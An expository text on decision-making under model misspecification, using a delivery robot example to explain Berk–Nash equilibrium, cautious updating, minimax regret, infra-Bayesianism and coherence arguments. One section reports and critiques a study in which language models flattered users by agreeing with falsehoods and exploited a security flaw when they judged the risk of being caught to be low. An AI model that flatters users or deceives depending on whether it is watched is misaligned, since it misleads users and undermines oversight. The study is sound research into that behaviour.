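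The robot's confidence in a model is therefore no evidence that the model is true, because the odds only compare its models with one another. If two models are equally close to the truth, its beliefs may never settle on one. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) gives the example of someone who tosses a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 1/4 and 3/4.

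### The worn bridge

The robot's route had no effect on what it read on the notice. Now suppose that the bridge's approach ramp wears under the robot's weight and recovers when the robot stays away. The bridge is open on 90% of days if the robot stayed away the day before, and on 30% if it drove there. The robot considers every constant rate of opening from 0 to 1, but no model in which the rate depends on what it did the day before.

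Suppose first that the robot sees the bridge only when it goes there, and that its designer sends it there on each of its first 100 days. It finds the bridge open about 30% of the time and comes to believe that this is the bridge's fixed rate. It therefore values the bridge at about 3 a day and takes the road from then on, earning 6 a day. After one day's rest, the bridge's chance of being open returns to 90%, but the robot never goes back to find out.

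If the robot can also see the bridge from the road, its estimate of how often the bridge is open keeps changing. While the robot stays on the road, the bridge is open on 90% of days, so the estimate rises. Once the estimate passes 60%, the robot switches to the bridge, which is soon open on only 30% of days. The estimate then falls below 60%, and the robot goes back to the road. It ends up using the bridge on half of all days, in runs averaging about three and a half days.

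| Behavior | Days the bridge is open | Average utility per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 30% | 3 |
| Always take the road | 90% | 6 |
| Swing between them, as the robot does | 60% | 5.4 |
| Toss a coin each day | 60% | 6 |
| Alternate | 60% | 7.5 |

Alternating on purpose would earn 9 and 6 on successive days, an average of 7.5. But if the bridge were open at a constant rate θ, alternating would average 5θ + 3, halfway between the bridge's 10θ and the road's 6. So under each of the robot's models, always taking the better route would do at least as well as alternating.

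The view from the road costs the robot nothing, yet it lowers the robot's earnings from 6 to 5.4, much as trusting a sensor that was right only half the time lowered them to 5.5. The swinging robot satisfies all the premises about preferences. It updates by Bayes' theorem from a full-support prior and maximizes expected utility. No other rule dominates its rule across the worlds in its class, but that class does not include the true world.

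### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can come to rest. Their 2015 paper extends the idea to worlds like the worn bridge, where an action changes the conditions the agent faces next. A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets these conditions:

- The strategy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on the models closest to the truth. The divergence is an average over the situations the agent meets, weighted by how often it meets them.
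- Those frequencies are the ones that the strategy produces in the true world in the long run.

If the robot sees the bridge only when it goes there, always taking the road is an equilibrium. Any estimate up to 60% supports it, since the robot collects no data that could contradict the estimate. Always taking the bridge is not an equilibrium, because it produces an estimate of 30%, which favors the road. Tossing a coin each day is also an equilibrium, because the robot then finds the bridge open on 60% of its visits, so both routes seem to be worth 6.

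Esponda and Pouzo also define a stricter equilibrium, which must persist when the agent occasionally experiments. Always taking the road does not meet this requirement, because a robot that occasionally tried the bridge would find it open 90% of the time. The coin toss does meet it. Their example is a seller who does not realize that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. The seller can charge too much by overlooking that a high price reduces future sales, or too little by overlooking that a high price does relatively well after a recent sale.

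If the agent's class of models contains the true one, and the data single out one model in every situation, including those the agent never meets, then only truly optimal strategies are equilibria. Without such data, an agent whose class contains the true model can still settle on a suboptimal strategy, as the robot with the dogmatic prior did.

Esponda and Pouzo show that an impatient learner can settle only into an equilibrium. To show the same for a patient learner, which looks far ahead, they have to assume that it no longer expects to learn anything. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers agents whose actions never settle. If the frequencies of those actions settle, they form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided the closest models agree about the situations the agent meets.

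When the robot can see the bridge from the road, it uses the bridge on half of all days in every equilibrium. Swinging, tossing a coin and alternating are all equilibria, because each keeps the estimate at 60%, where the two routes tie. They earn 5.4, 6 and 7.5 respectively. In the robot's models, the order of its trips makes no difference, so it has no reason to choose the order that earns most.

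### Behavior that never settles

*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) studies which actions can persist, whether or not behavior settles down. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. One can find the rationalizable actions by starting with all actions and repeatedly removing those that aren't optimal under any belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions.

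For the robot with a view from the road, using either route yields data that favor the other. Neither route is self-justified alone, but together they form a self-justified set, so both are rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action a learner plays infinitely often lies in the largest self-justified set. A designer can use this result to rule out bad long-run behavior without simulating the learning, but must know the true world well enough to work out what data each action would produce.

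*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a method for finding these equilibria. An inner program finds the best strategy for a given model, and an outer program searches for the model closest to the data that this strategy produces.

### Sycophancy and deception in language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why language models flatter and deceive. In its account of sycophancy, a user states a falsehood and the language model either agrees or corrects the user. Agreeing earns a reward with probability a, and correcting earns one with probability c. The agent's world models have only one parameter, θ. In them, agreeing is rewarded with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so they cannot represent a world where both are usually rewarded.

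Suppose a is 0.7 and c is 0.9. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.7, infers that correcting would succeed only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both behaviors are equilibria, although correcting succeeds more often. If a is 0.3 and c is 0.4, each action seems worse than the other once the agent has tried it for long enough, so the agent cycles between them like the swinging robot. Correcting, the honest action, is the only rationalizable one when c is above 0.5 and a is below it. An agent that knew the true probabilities would correct whenever c exceeded a, which covers twice as many combinations of a and c.

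When both actions are equilibria, the one the agent settles on may depend on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows this for an agent that repeatedly draws a model at random from its posterior and acts on it. The agent ends up in one equilibrium or the other with calculable probabilities.

Xu and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025: two Qwen models, two GPT models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sycophancy experiment, a model had to maximize a "user satisfaction score" by choosing whether to agree with the user or correct them. It saw its last ten choices and their rewards, and could learn only from that record because its weights did not change. Xu and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid of values for a and c, did ten runs of 50 steps for each combination, and measured behavior at the end of each run.

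The results broadly match the predictions. Models rarely agreed with the falsehood when a was low and c was high, and almost always did when a was high and c was low. Results varied widely when both were high, and the models switched actions most often when both were low. But Xu and colleagues assumed that training had already led the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, and the experiment did not measure what the models believed. A rule with no beliefs, "repeat what was just rewarded, otherwise switch", also switches most when rewards are rare. It switches on 70% of steps if both actions succeed 30% of the time, and on 20% if both succeed 80% of the time. A learner with an accurate model class and a ten-step memory could get stuck too, since after ten agreements its memory holds no evidence about correcting.

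In the deception experiment, a model chose between reporting a security flaw, for a sure 10 points, and exploiting it. Exploiting earned 100 points if nobody caught the model and cost 100 if somebody did. Exploiting is worth 100 − 200r at a risk r of being caught, so reporting is better when r is above 0.45. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used three system prompts:

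- The overconfident prompt told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely changed its mind. It exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when the experimenters always caught it.
- The pessimistic prompt told the model that the risk was above 90%. It almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk.
- The conflicted prompt told the model to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely above 0.45.

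Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's priors determine whether it is safe, regardless of the true risk. But the experimenters wrote those priors into the prompts, so the extreme results mostly show that the models followed instructions against the evidence. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which changes its goals as well as its beliefs. The conflicted prompt is more informative, and behavior under it did respond to the true risk. The experiments therefore illustrate the theory but are weak evidence that misspecified world models cause sycophancy or deception in ordinary use.

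The paper proposes building agents that cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe acts, for example by preventing a risk-assessing module from reporting a risk below some floor. This is deliberate misspecification, and the right floor depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the critical risk would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and a floor of 0.5 would no longer prevent deception.

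### More cautious updating

If Bayesian updating can make an agent certain of a false model, holding back may help. Bervoets and colleagues study the rule

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior,

where γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n after n of them. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to the mixture of its models that is closest to the truth, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single model.

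In the example where the bridge is open on 55% of days, the cautious robot ends up with a weight of 7/12 on the 80% model and 5/12 on the 20% model. It then predicts exactly a 55% chance that the bridge is open, values the bridge at 5.5 and takes the road, while the Bayesian robot keeps taking the bridge. The cautious robot gives up dynamic consistency, but the plans it abandons were best only according to probabilities that turned out to be badly wrong.

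Better predictions don't always mean better beliefs about the state. Suppose the bridge is either open or closed all season, and a lamp is green on two thirds of days if the bridge is open. The robot thinks the lamp is green on 90% of days if the bridge is open and on 10% if it is closed. If the bridge is open, the Bayesian robot becomes certain of this, because two thirds is closer to 90% than to 10%. The cautious robot settles on a probability of 17/24, or about 0.71, that the bridge is open, because this makes its predicted rate of green match the lamp's actual rate. If the road were worth 8, the cautious robot would stay on it forever and lose 2 a day.

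If the robot has the meanings of the lamp's colors reversed, the Bayesian robot becomes certain that the open bridge is closed, while the cautious robot still assigns "open" a probability of 7/24. Bervoets and colleagues find that caution brings belief closer to the true state exactly when a Bayesian would fail to learn it. An agent that doesn't know whether its model class is misspecified cannot tell whether caution would bring its belief closer to the truth.

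Reacting slowly is not enough to get this benefit. A rule that weakens each observation by raising the Bayesian update to a small power eventually reaches the same beliefs as standard Bayesian updating. The theorem also assumes a finite list of models and data that do not depend on the agent's actions. Cautious updating would not help the robot at the worn bridge, because a mixture of constant rates still predicts the same rate after use as after rest. Another approach is to keep Bayesian updating but choose actions by their worst case over a set of models.

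### Agents inside the world they model

Making the model class large enough to contain the truth would avoid misspecification, but this is especially hard for an agent that is part of the world it models. The robot's memory is in the world, so a complete model of the world would have to describe that memory, including the model stored in it. Other agents that learn about the robot make the problem worse, because their behavior depends on what the robot does, which in turn depends on its model of them.

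Suppose two identical robots share a bridge that can carry only one. A robot that crosses alone gets 10, but if both go to the bridge, both get 0. A robot that takes the other route gets 6. Each day, each robot sees which route the other took. It assumes that the other goes to the bridge at a constant rate, and goes there itself if it estimates this rate at below 40%. Since the robots start alike and see the same things, they always choose the same route. They both go to the bridge on 40% of days, get 0 on those days, and average 3.6 overall. If they took turns, each would average 8.

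Meulemans and colleagues explain why it may not help for each robot to add a model of the other as a learner. The new model changes the first robot's best policy, so the second robot faces a policy that may be missing from its own model class. If the second robot adds that policy, its behavior changes, and the first robot's class may be wrong again. To avoid this loop, the class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best policies of agents that reason with it.

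The grain-of-truth condition requires an agent's prior to give the truth some positive weight. When it holds, the total loss from bad predictions grows only with the logarithm of one over that weight, even if the world keeps changing. If the weight is one in a million, the total loss is at most about twice what it would be with a weight of one in a thousand.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor they call the Reflective Universal Inductor exists and satisfies the condition. Its class includes every computable universe and universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Since the agent also predicts its own actions, it can learn that similar agents tend to act alike. Each robot at the shared bridge could then learn that the other always arrives when it does, and would stay on the road for 6. The robot is treating its own act as evidence of what the other will do, as evidential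 decision theory does, so a causal decision theorist won't accept this reasoning.

The proof shows that the grain-of-truth condition is consistent, even for agents that model one another. But the proof concerns an idealized predictor. A designer who has to fit a model class into a real robot still has no general reason to expect the class to contain the truth.

### Signs that no model fits

Tests of whether an agent's preferences are coherent cannot detect misspecification. On any one day, the robot at the worn bridge would pass Echenique and Saito's test, since some combination of probabilities and utilities explains its choices. To detect misspecification, an observer has to compare the agent's predictions with what happens.

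One test compares predicted earnings with actual earnings. The robot that swings between routes chooses the bridge only when it values the bridge at more than 6, so it expects at least 6 every day, but it averages 5.4. Over a long enough period, chance cannot explain the shortfall. The robot that settled on the road expects 6 and gets 6, so it passes this test even though it could have earned 7.5.

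In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) predict an agent's return before it acts. The agent learns a posterior over models from a fixed dataset, and the prediction is the median return of its policy across models drawn from that posterior. On simulated robotics tasks, actual returns fell within the predicted range once the experimenters had calibrated the model. They also prove that the expected divergence between the learned model and the true dynamics bounds the agent's regret. If the model class is misspecified in situations that matter, this divergence cannot shrink to zero, so the bound never becomes tight.

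A forecast of this kind also depends on which situations the records cover. Suppose a robot alternated between taking the bridge and not taking it, and recorded the bridge's status only when it went there. The bridge is open in 90% of its records. A constant-rate model fitted to these records forecasts that always taking the bridge would earn 9 a day, but that policy would actually earn 3.

An observer can also check whether the agent's errors depend on something its models leave out. Suppose the bridge was open on 18 of 20 days after a rest and on 6 of 20 days after use. The best model with separate rates for the two kinds of day makes these data about 3,600 times as probable as the best model with a single rate. This is strong evidence against every constant rate, even allowing for the extra parameter. But the observer has to think of yesterday's route as a possible cause and needs records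 of both kinds of day. A robot that never leaves the road does not produce these records, so someone has to send it to the bridge.

Beliefs that never settle are another sign that none of the agent's models fits the world. Bervoets and colleagues suggest a test based on their cautious rule. If the class contains the truth and no two models in it make the same predictions, the agent's belief should approach certainty in one model. If the belief stays spread over several, the class is probably misspecified. They don't say how long to wait or how much spread to allow. The test also misses some cases, since a cautious agent can become certain of a single false model when no mixture fits better.

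## Choose a rule when no prior can be trusted

A robot that suspects all its models are wrong has little reason to trust a prior over them. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules that guard against the worst case instead of averaging over the models with a single prior.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin expected utility rates each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors, as the bettor at Ellsberg's urn did. If the set contains every prior, the rating is the option's utility in its worst state. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its utility and that of the best available option in that state. Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

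With its sensor, the delivery robot faces these figures.

| Rule | Utility if open | Utility if closed | Regret if open | Regret if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Follow the sensor | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Always take the road | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A maximin robot that allows every prior takes the road, since any other rule yields less than 6 on closed days. A minimax-regret robot randomizes between following the sensor and taking the road. If it follows the sensor with probability m, its regret is 4 − 3.2m on open days and 1.2m on closed days. At m = 10/11 both equal 12/11, or about 1.09, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

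Both choices are Bayes-optimal for some prior, as the complete class theorem leads us to expect. The road is optimal for any prior probability of "open" up to 3/11. The mixture is optimal only at 3/11, where following the sensor and taking the road tie. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain this with a game in which nature picks a prior to hurt the agent as much as possible and the agent picks a rule. In equilibrium, the agent's rule is a best response to nature's prior, so it is Bayes-optimal for that prior. But this "least favorable" prior depends on the criterion and the available rules, and the agent need not believe it.

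### An implied prior that moves

Without the sensor, the robot can only randomize between the bridge and the road. If it takes the bridge with probability m, its expected regret is 4(1 − m) on open days and 6m on closed days. The minimax-regret choice is m = 0.4, with a worst-case expected regret of 2.4. This mixture is Bayes-optimal only if the prior probability of an open day is 0.6, which makes the two routes equally good in expectation.

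The prior that fits the robot's behavior has risen from 3/11 to 0.6, although the robot has learned nothing about the bridge. A Bayesian with a prior of 3/11 would always take the road once the sensor was gone, and one with a prior of 0.6 would always follow the sensor while it had one. No single prior fits both choices, so a robot that follows minimax regret is not acting as a Bayesian here.

On the graph of reachable points, a Bayesian's prior fixes a slope, which determines the rule. Minimax regret instead picks the point on the edge where the two regrets are equal. The implied prior is the edge's slope at that point, so removing the sensor changed the implied prior by changing the edge.

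The robot's ranking violates the independence axiom. Without the sensor, the robot prefers the road, which has a worst regret of 4, to the bridge, which has a worst regret of 6. But it prefers the mixture, which has a worst regret of 2.4, to both. Under independence, an agent that prefers the road to the bridge must also prefer the road to any mixture of the two.

Maximin violates independence too. Suppose a ferry runs only when the bridge is closed, and is worth 10 then and 0 otherwise. Maximin rates the bridge and the ferry at 0 each, but a coin toss between them at 5. With the sensor, a maximin robot prefers the road to any use of the bridge and to any use of the ferry. No single prior justifies both preferences, because the first requires a prior of at most 3/11 and the second a prior of at least 8/11. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains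 that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state.

Minimax regret gives up a second axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that adding an option the agent doesn't choose leave its choice among the others unchanged. Suppose the robot has no sensor and the ferry becomes available. The best option on closed days is now worth 10, so the road's regret on those days rises from 0 to 4 and the bridge's from 6 to 10. Always taking the road has a worst regret of 4, and every other mixture has a larger one. The robot therefore stops using the bridge because of a ferry it never takes. (Removing the sensor did not involve this second failure, because the best utilities available stayed at 10 and 6.)

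*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no single preference ranking can represent choices of this kind. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that this failure is very common under minimax regret. In an example from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), an investor changes an investment after learning that there is no life on Mars.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that such axioms can't soundly be used to judge a rule without considering the context of the decision. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) agrees with Sen and adds that a minimax-regret choice is never dominated when it is unique. This defense is reasonable for a single choice from a fixed list of options, but weaker for an agent that keeps discovering options, because each discovery could change how it chooses among the old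 ones.

### After the reading

Suppose the minimax-regret robot reads its sensor and then applies its rule again. Either reading can occur in either state, so if the robot allowed every prior before the reading, it has to allow every posterior after it. It therefore takes the bridge with probability 0.4 whatever the reading is. It averages 7.6 on open days and 3.6 on closed days, while its original plan would have averaged 8.9 and 4.9, so the rule it follows after reconsidering is dominated.

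The agent could stick to its plan. Lim and Park prove that the plan stays optimal after the reading if the agent updates the least favorable prior by Bayes' theorem. For the robot, the reading "open" raises the probability from 3/11 to exactly 0.6, at which the two routes are equally good. Lim and Park then ask whether anyone would find this posterior credible.

Their example, taken from Jörg Stoye, is a trial that assigns 1,100 patients to two treatments by coin toss. In the trial, 550 of the 1,000 patients on the old treatment recover, as do 99 of the 100 on the new one. The minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number of recoveries. This gives 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new, so the rule selects the old one. Every least favorable prior assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023, but the observed difference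 is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02.

Fair coin tosses would practically never divide 1,100 patients this unevenly, so the case alone is weak evidence of how the rule usually performs. But in simulations with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park found that the rule had a non-negligible probability of rejecting treatments that a standard test would accept, especially when recovery rates were near 0 or 1.

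One proposal is that the agent assign probabilities to the possible results and commit in advance to a cautious method for each, such as guarding against the worst case within a confidence region. The best plan beforehand then never conflicts with the choice the agent makes after seeing the result. The agent needs a probability for each result, but not for each state.

### A penalty for leaving the models

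Maximin over a set of models still trusts the set. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that trust. Their agent has a set Q of models that it takes seriously, but it also considers every other probability distribution p, with a penalty that grows with the distance from p to the nearest model in Q. In the most tractable version, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and the value of an act f is

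V(f) = the minimum over p of [expected utility of f under p + λ × D(p, Q)].

The number λ sets the price of leaving the models, so a lower λ means more fear of misspecification. When λ is infinite, the rule becomes maximin over Q. For finite λ, the formula reduces to

V(f) = the minimum over q in Q of −λ ln Σ q(s) × e^(−u(f(s))/λ), summed over all states s.

Suppose the robot has no sensor and two models, which give "open" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The bridge is worth 7 under the first and 8 under the second, so it beats the road under both. With λ = 100, the bridge is valued at 6.89 and the robot takes it, but with λ = 10 the value falls to 5.84 and the robot takes the road. The worst case behind that lower value gives "open" a probability of about 0.46, which is below the probability in either model.

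With the sensor, this rule also makes a Bayes-optimal choice. Suppose the robot has one model, which gives "open" a probability of 0.5, and we average over the sensor's known errors first. If λ is above about 4.5, the robot follows the sensor, as an ordinary Bayesian would. At λ = 2, it follows the sensor with probability 0.45 and otherwise takes the road. This mixture is optimal for a prior of 3/11. As λ approaches 0, the robot always takes the road.

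The axioms behind the rule describe an agent with two rankings. The first is incomplete because it compares two options only when their order is the same under all the agent's models, after allowing for misspecification. The agent chooses by the second, which places a sure result above an uncertain one unless the first ranking supports the uncertain one. A later version by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extends the approach to a Bayesian formulation.

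This rule gives up more of independence than maximin does, because its choices depend on the size of the stakes. The robot with two models and λ = 10 prefers the road. Suppose the depot first cancels the job with a known probability of 0.9, and a canceled job is worth 0. The road is now worth 0.6 and the bridge 0.69, so the robot plans to take the bridge. If the job goes ahead, the robot prefers the road again. Hammond's argument relies on this conflict between plan and choice. The axioms also don't determine λ, so a designer who couldn't defend a prior now has to defend a value for λ.

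### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, combines worst-case choice with learning. It starts from the idea that an agent may learn a true property of its world even if all its models fall short of the truth. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, gives the example of the property that every other bit in a sequence is 0. A hypothesis of this kind corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent can hold an ordinary prior over several hypotheses, but it evaluates each one by its worst case.

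To keep such an agent to its plans, the theory replaces each probability distribution μ with a pair that also has a weight w and an offset b. The value of a policy under the pair is

w × (average return under μ) + b,

and the agent picks the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. When the agent observes something, it restricts μ to the branch that occurred. It then adds to b the return that its plan would have earned, on average, on the branches that did not occur. Finally, it rescales all the pairs in the same way, which changes no choice.

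Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two worlds, Copy or Reverse Heads, and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" when the coin lands tails, because this helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads.

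Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both worlds, and each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. An agent that looks only at the present branch is therefore indifferent between the answers, and the offsets break the tie.

| World | Offset from the tails branch | Total for saying "heads" | Total for saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
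| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", which is what it would have planned before the toss if it could not randomize. But its choice now depends on a branch that did not occur, which violates Hammond's consistency premise.

The worst-case rule can also handle predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts against that prediction. An environment with an infinite reward is never the worst case, so only environments with a correct prediction affect the agent's choice. The agent then chooses as if its policy determined the prediction. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the Nirvana trick. It gives the agent the right incentives, but only because the designer has built the link between policy and prediction into the hypotheses.

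### What a cautious learner can guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that agents can learn hypotheses of this kind. In the paper's framework, a model assigns a set of probability distributions to each action. Nature may pick a different distribution from the set each time, and its choice may depend on the agent's past behavior. A model is true if nature always picks from the model's sets.

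The worn bridge shows why this is useful. There, the Bayesian robot that swung between routes averaged 5.4. The model "whatever the robot does, the chance that the bridge is open is between 30% and 90%" is true, although it omits the effect of wear. In this model's worst case, the bridge is worth 3 and the road 6, so the robot can guarantee 6 a day by taking the road. A learner with low regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense would average at least about 6 in the long run. It might still miss the 7.5 that alternating earns, because regret here is the shortfall from the best guaranteed value, not from the value of the best possible policy.

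The learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each model bets against the market's current forecast, and the algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. A true model would profit reliably if the forecasts stayed far outside its sets, but no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the forecasts cannot stay there for long. Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards.

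If the rewards in an episode are suitably bounded, total regret over T episodes of H steps, with S conditions and A actions, is at most on the order of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T, but depended less on S. After adjusting for different reward scales and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 conditions and 4 actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with √T.

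### The first experiments

In 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reported a first working agent, for small problems in which each choice is independent of the others. Given a single pair instead of a set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

One experiment offered two options that gave a reward of 1 with unknown probability, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second option, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them took the first option. This comparison is weak evidence for the new method because, as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with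 a uniform prior would also have taken the second option.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one, the agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. It took only the closed box when accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was lower. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, as the robot did with the operator who ran a copy of its program.

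The third experiment tested caution more directly. One option paid 1 with probability 0.7, the other paid 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, the Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always took the option with the highest expected reward.

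| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but much better than one with a badly wrong prior. When risky worlds were rare, the cautious agent's regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. An agent loses that much by taking the worse option 99 times, so the cautious agent almost never took the better one. The paper adds that its agent's worst-case regret still grows in proportion to time, and that larger problems and multi-step decisions still need to be studied.

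### When caution is worth its cost

Caution is most attractive when a mistake is permanent, like the fall into the river, and there is little reason to trust the prior. A guarantee that holds across a set of models also requires less knowledge than one that holds only if the agent's list of models includes the exact truth.

But a large enough set of models makes evidence useless. If the robot's sensor were right 99% of the time, following it would yield 9.96 on open days and 5.94 on closed days. A maximin robot that allows every prior would still ignore the sensor and take the road, giving up 3.96 on open days to gain 0.06 on closed ones. If the robot allowed only priors between 0.3 and 0.7, it would follow even the original sensor, because doing so has an expected utility of at least 6.12 over that range. So the designer has to choose the range, and that choice matters as much as choosing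 a single prior would.

If we treat the median losses in the trap experiment as typical, we can roughly estimate that the cautious agent does better on average than the Bayesian with a prior of 1% once risky worlds make up more than about 6% of the total. To use this figure, a designer has to estimate how likely risky worlds are, which the cautious agent was meant to make unnecessary. The estimate can be much cruder than a full prior, though, because the designer only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 6%.

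## Check whether preferences are coherent and stay so

A robot that guards against the worst case still needs utilities, such as the 10 it assigns to a fast delivery. Savage's theorem derives utilities from preferences it assumes are complete and transitive, while the complete class theorem takes utilities as given. A learning agent's preferences must also stay coherent as changes in its model alter what they are about.

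### A money pump against a cycle

Suppose the robot prefers a morning delivery slot to a noon slot, noon to evening, and evening to morning, and would pay 0.1 for any swap it likes. It starts with the morning slot. A trader offers it evening for morning, then noon for evening, then morning for noon. The robot pays each time and ends up with the slot it started with, 0.3 poorer.

If a refusal ends the trading, a robot that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this loss. It foresees that accepting the second offer would lead to the third and leave it with the morning slot, which it likes less than the evening slot. So it buys the evening slot and refuses the second offer.

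A different series of offers leads even this robot to pay a fee it could have avoided. It can take the morning slot now for a fee of 0.1, or wait. If it waits, it can take noon, or wait again and choose between evening and a free morning slot. It would choose evening at the last step, so it would take noon at the step before. The robot therefore expects to end up with noon if it waits, and because it prefers morning to noon, it pays the fee. It could have had the morning slot free by waiting twice, but only if it had stuck to that plan despite later preferring evening.

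### A gap is harder to exploit

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, so that any small improvement to one makes it prefer that one, or it may have a gap in its preferences, so that a small improvement can leave it undecided. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, who is no closer to a decision when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness forbids such gaps, but an agent that has to choose can still have them, because it can choose arbitrarily.

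Suppose the robot has time for one more trip. It prefers delivering Ann's parcel on time to delivering it ten minutes late, but it can't compare either option with delivering Ben's parcel. It starts with the on-time delivery to Ann. The depot offers to exchange this for the delivery to Ben, and then to exchange that for the late delivery to Ann. The robot's preferences permit both exchanges, which would leave it with a late delivery when it could have had one on time. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each offer, this happens a quarter of the time.

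But the robot's preferences never force this result. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, once the robot has given up the timely delivery to Ann, it refuses the late one and keeps Ben's job. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the late delivery to Ben's job.

The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Suppose the robot has turned down X and must now choose between A, which is worse than X, and B. The policy requires it to take B. This could go against its preferences only if B were worse than A. But then, by transitivity, B would also be worse than X, and a robot that looked ahead would not have turned down X to face this choice. Gustafsson's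 main objection to resolute choice, that it makes an agent act against its present preferences, therefore doesn't apply under these conditions.

### Whether any theorem requires coherence

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a representation of preferences from axioms and don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated rules, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

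Gustafsson's book offers money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on substantive assumptions, and that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three lose their support too.

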